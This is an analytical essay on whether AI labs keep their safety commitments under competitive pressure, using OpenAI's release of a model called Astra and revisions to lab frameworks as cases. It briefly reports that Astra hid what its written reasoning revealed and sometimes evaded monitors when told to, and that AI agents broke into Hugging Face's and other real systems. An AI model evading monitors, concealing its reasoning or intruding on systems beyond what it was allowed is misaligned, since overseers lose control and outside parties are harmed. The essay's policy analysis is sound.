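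Some training and testing of Astra continued during the slowdown, under the stricter security rules. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that its framework allowed work to resume once it had specified the safeguards. But OpenAI specified the safeguards itself, so it largely controlled how long the slowdown lasted. OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (September 1, 2026) that the model had reached the Critical level, and released it two days later.

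By then, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company had added stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies of the model, and an alignment test that the model had to pass before staff could use it. The company also found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI disclosed this weakness and released the model, relying partly on its finding that Astra was less likely to break security rules.

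OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced on August 18 that it was rewriting the framework, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version by early December.

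Still, OpenAI did more here than a simple reading of North would predict, even though the practice was very expensive, outsiders could not easily have checked whether it was happening, and competitors kept working.

Each of the three ideas can explain the slowdown that followed. The relative price of going ahead had risen, because in July OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and a more capable model might do worse or attack OpenAI itself. Anthropic had then found that its own models had breached real systems during testing, so the danger was not limited to one company. The scare may also have made people willing to make sacrifices again.

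OpenAI's new monitoring rules also reduce what employees risk by acting on their convictions. When the system raises its most serious alert, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. An engineer who stops a training run under this rule is following instructions rather than defying a manager. Stopping the run still costs the company just as much, but the engineer risks much less. If North is right, this rule should last longer than one that relies on an employee's courage.

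The Midas Project says OpenAI left the risk tiers out of three releases. This is a problem for the theory, which predicts that quick, visible practices with legal backing are the most likely to survive competition. Publishing the tiers would have taken little time, anyone could notice the omission, and California law at least arguably required the information. A defender of the theory could say that publishing them would have been expensive, because admitting a serious risk of losing control of a model might invite lawsuits. That may be true, but with enough adjustments like this, the theory can explain any outcome.

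### The danger of fitting the theory to known results

Anyone who rates the cost of a safety practice in December 2026 already knows what happened to it, so a practice that labs dropped will look high-cost and one that they kept will look low-cost or well protected. The table above has this problem. It also rates cost, visibility and backing each as low, medium or high, which gives 27 possible combinations for only seven practices, so almost any set of results would allow a plausible explanation of which factor mattered.

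Explaining a lab's decisions by relative prices adds to the difficulty, because the explanation fits opposite decisions. An observer can say that a lab cut a test because delay had become too expensive, or that it extended the test because accidents had become even more expensive.

The coding behind Zhu's study is public and would allow a fairer test. Researchers could show older versions of the frameworks to people who have not followed the labs and ask how much delay each commitment would cause. They could then check whether the labs had weakened those with longer estimated delays more often. Engineers at the labs could estimate the delays better than outsiders, but they would usually know which commitments had been weakened.

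The choice of revision would matter a good deal. When Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with 3.0, it weakened, removed or moved 56 of the 69 commitments that Zhu traced. These must have included commitments that would cause little delay as well as ones that would cause a lot, which suggests that a wholesale rewrite doesn't select commitments by delay in the way the theory implies. Google DeepMind's revision of April 2026 would be more informative, because the company weakened, removed or moved 6 of 39 commitments and strengthened 10. If those 6 would not have caused longer delays than the 10 it strengthened, that would count against the prediction, although 16 changes are too few to settle it.
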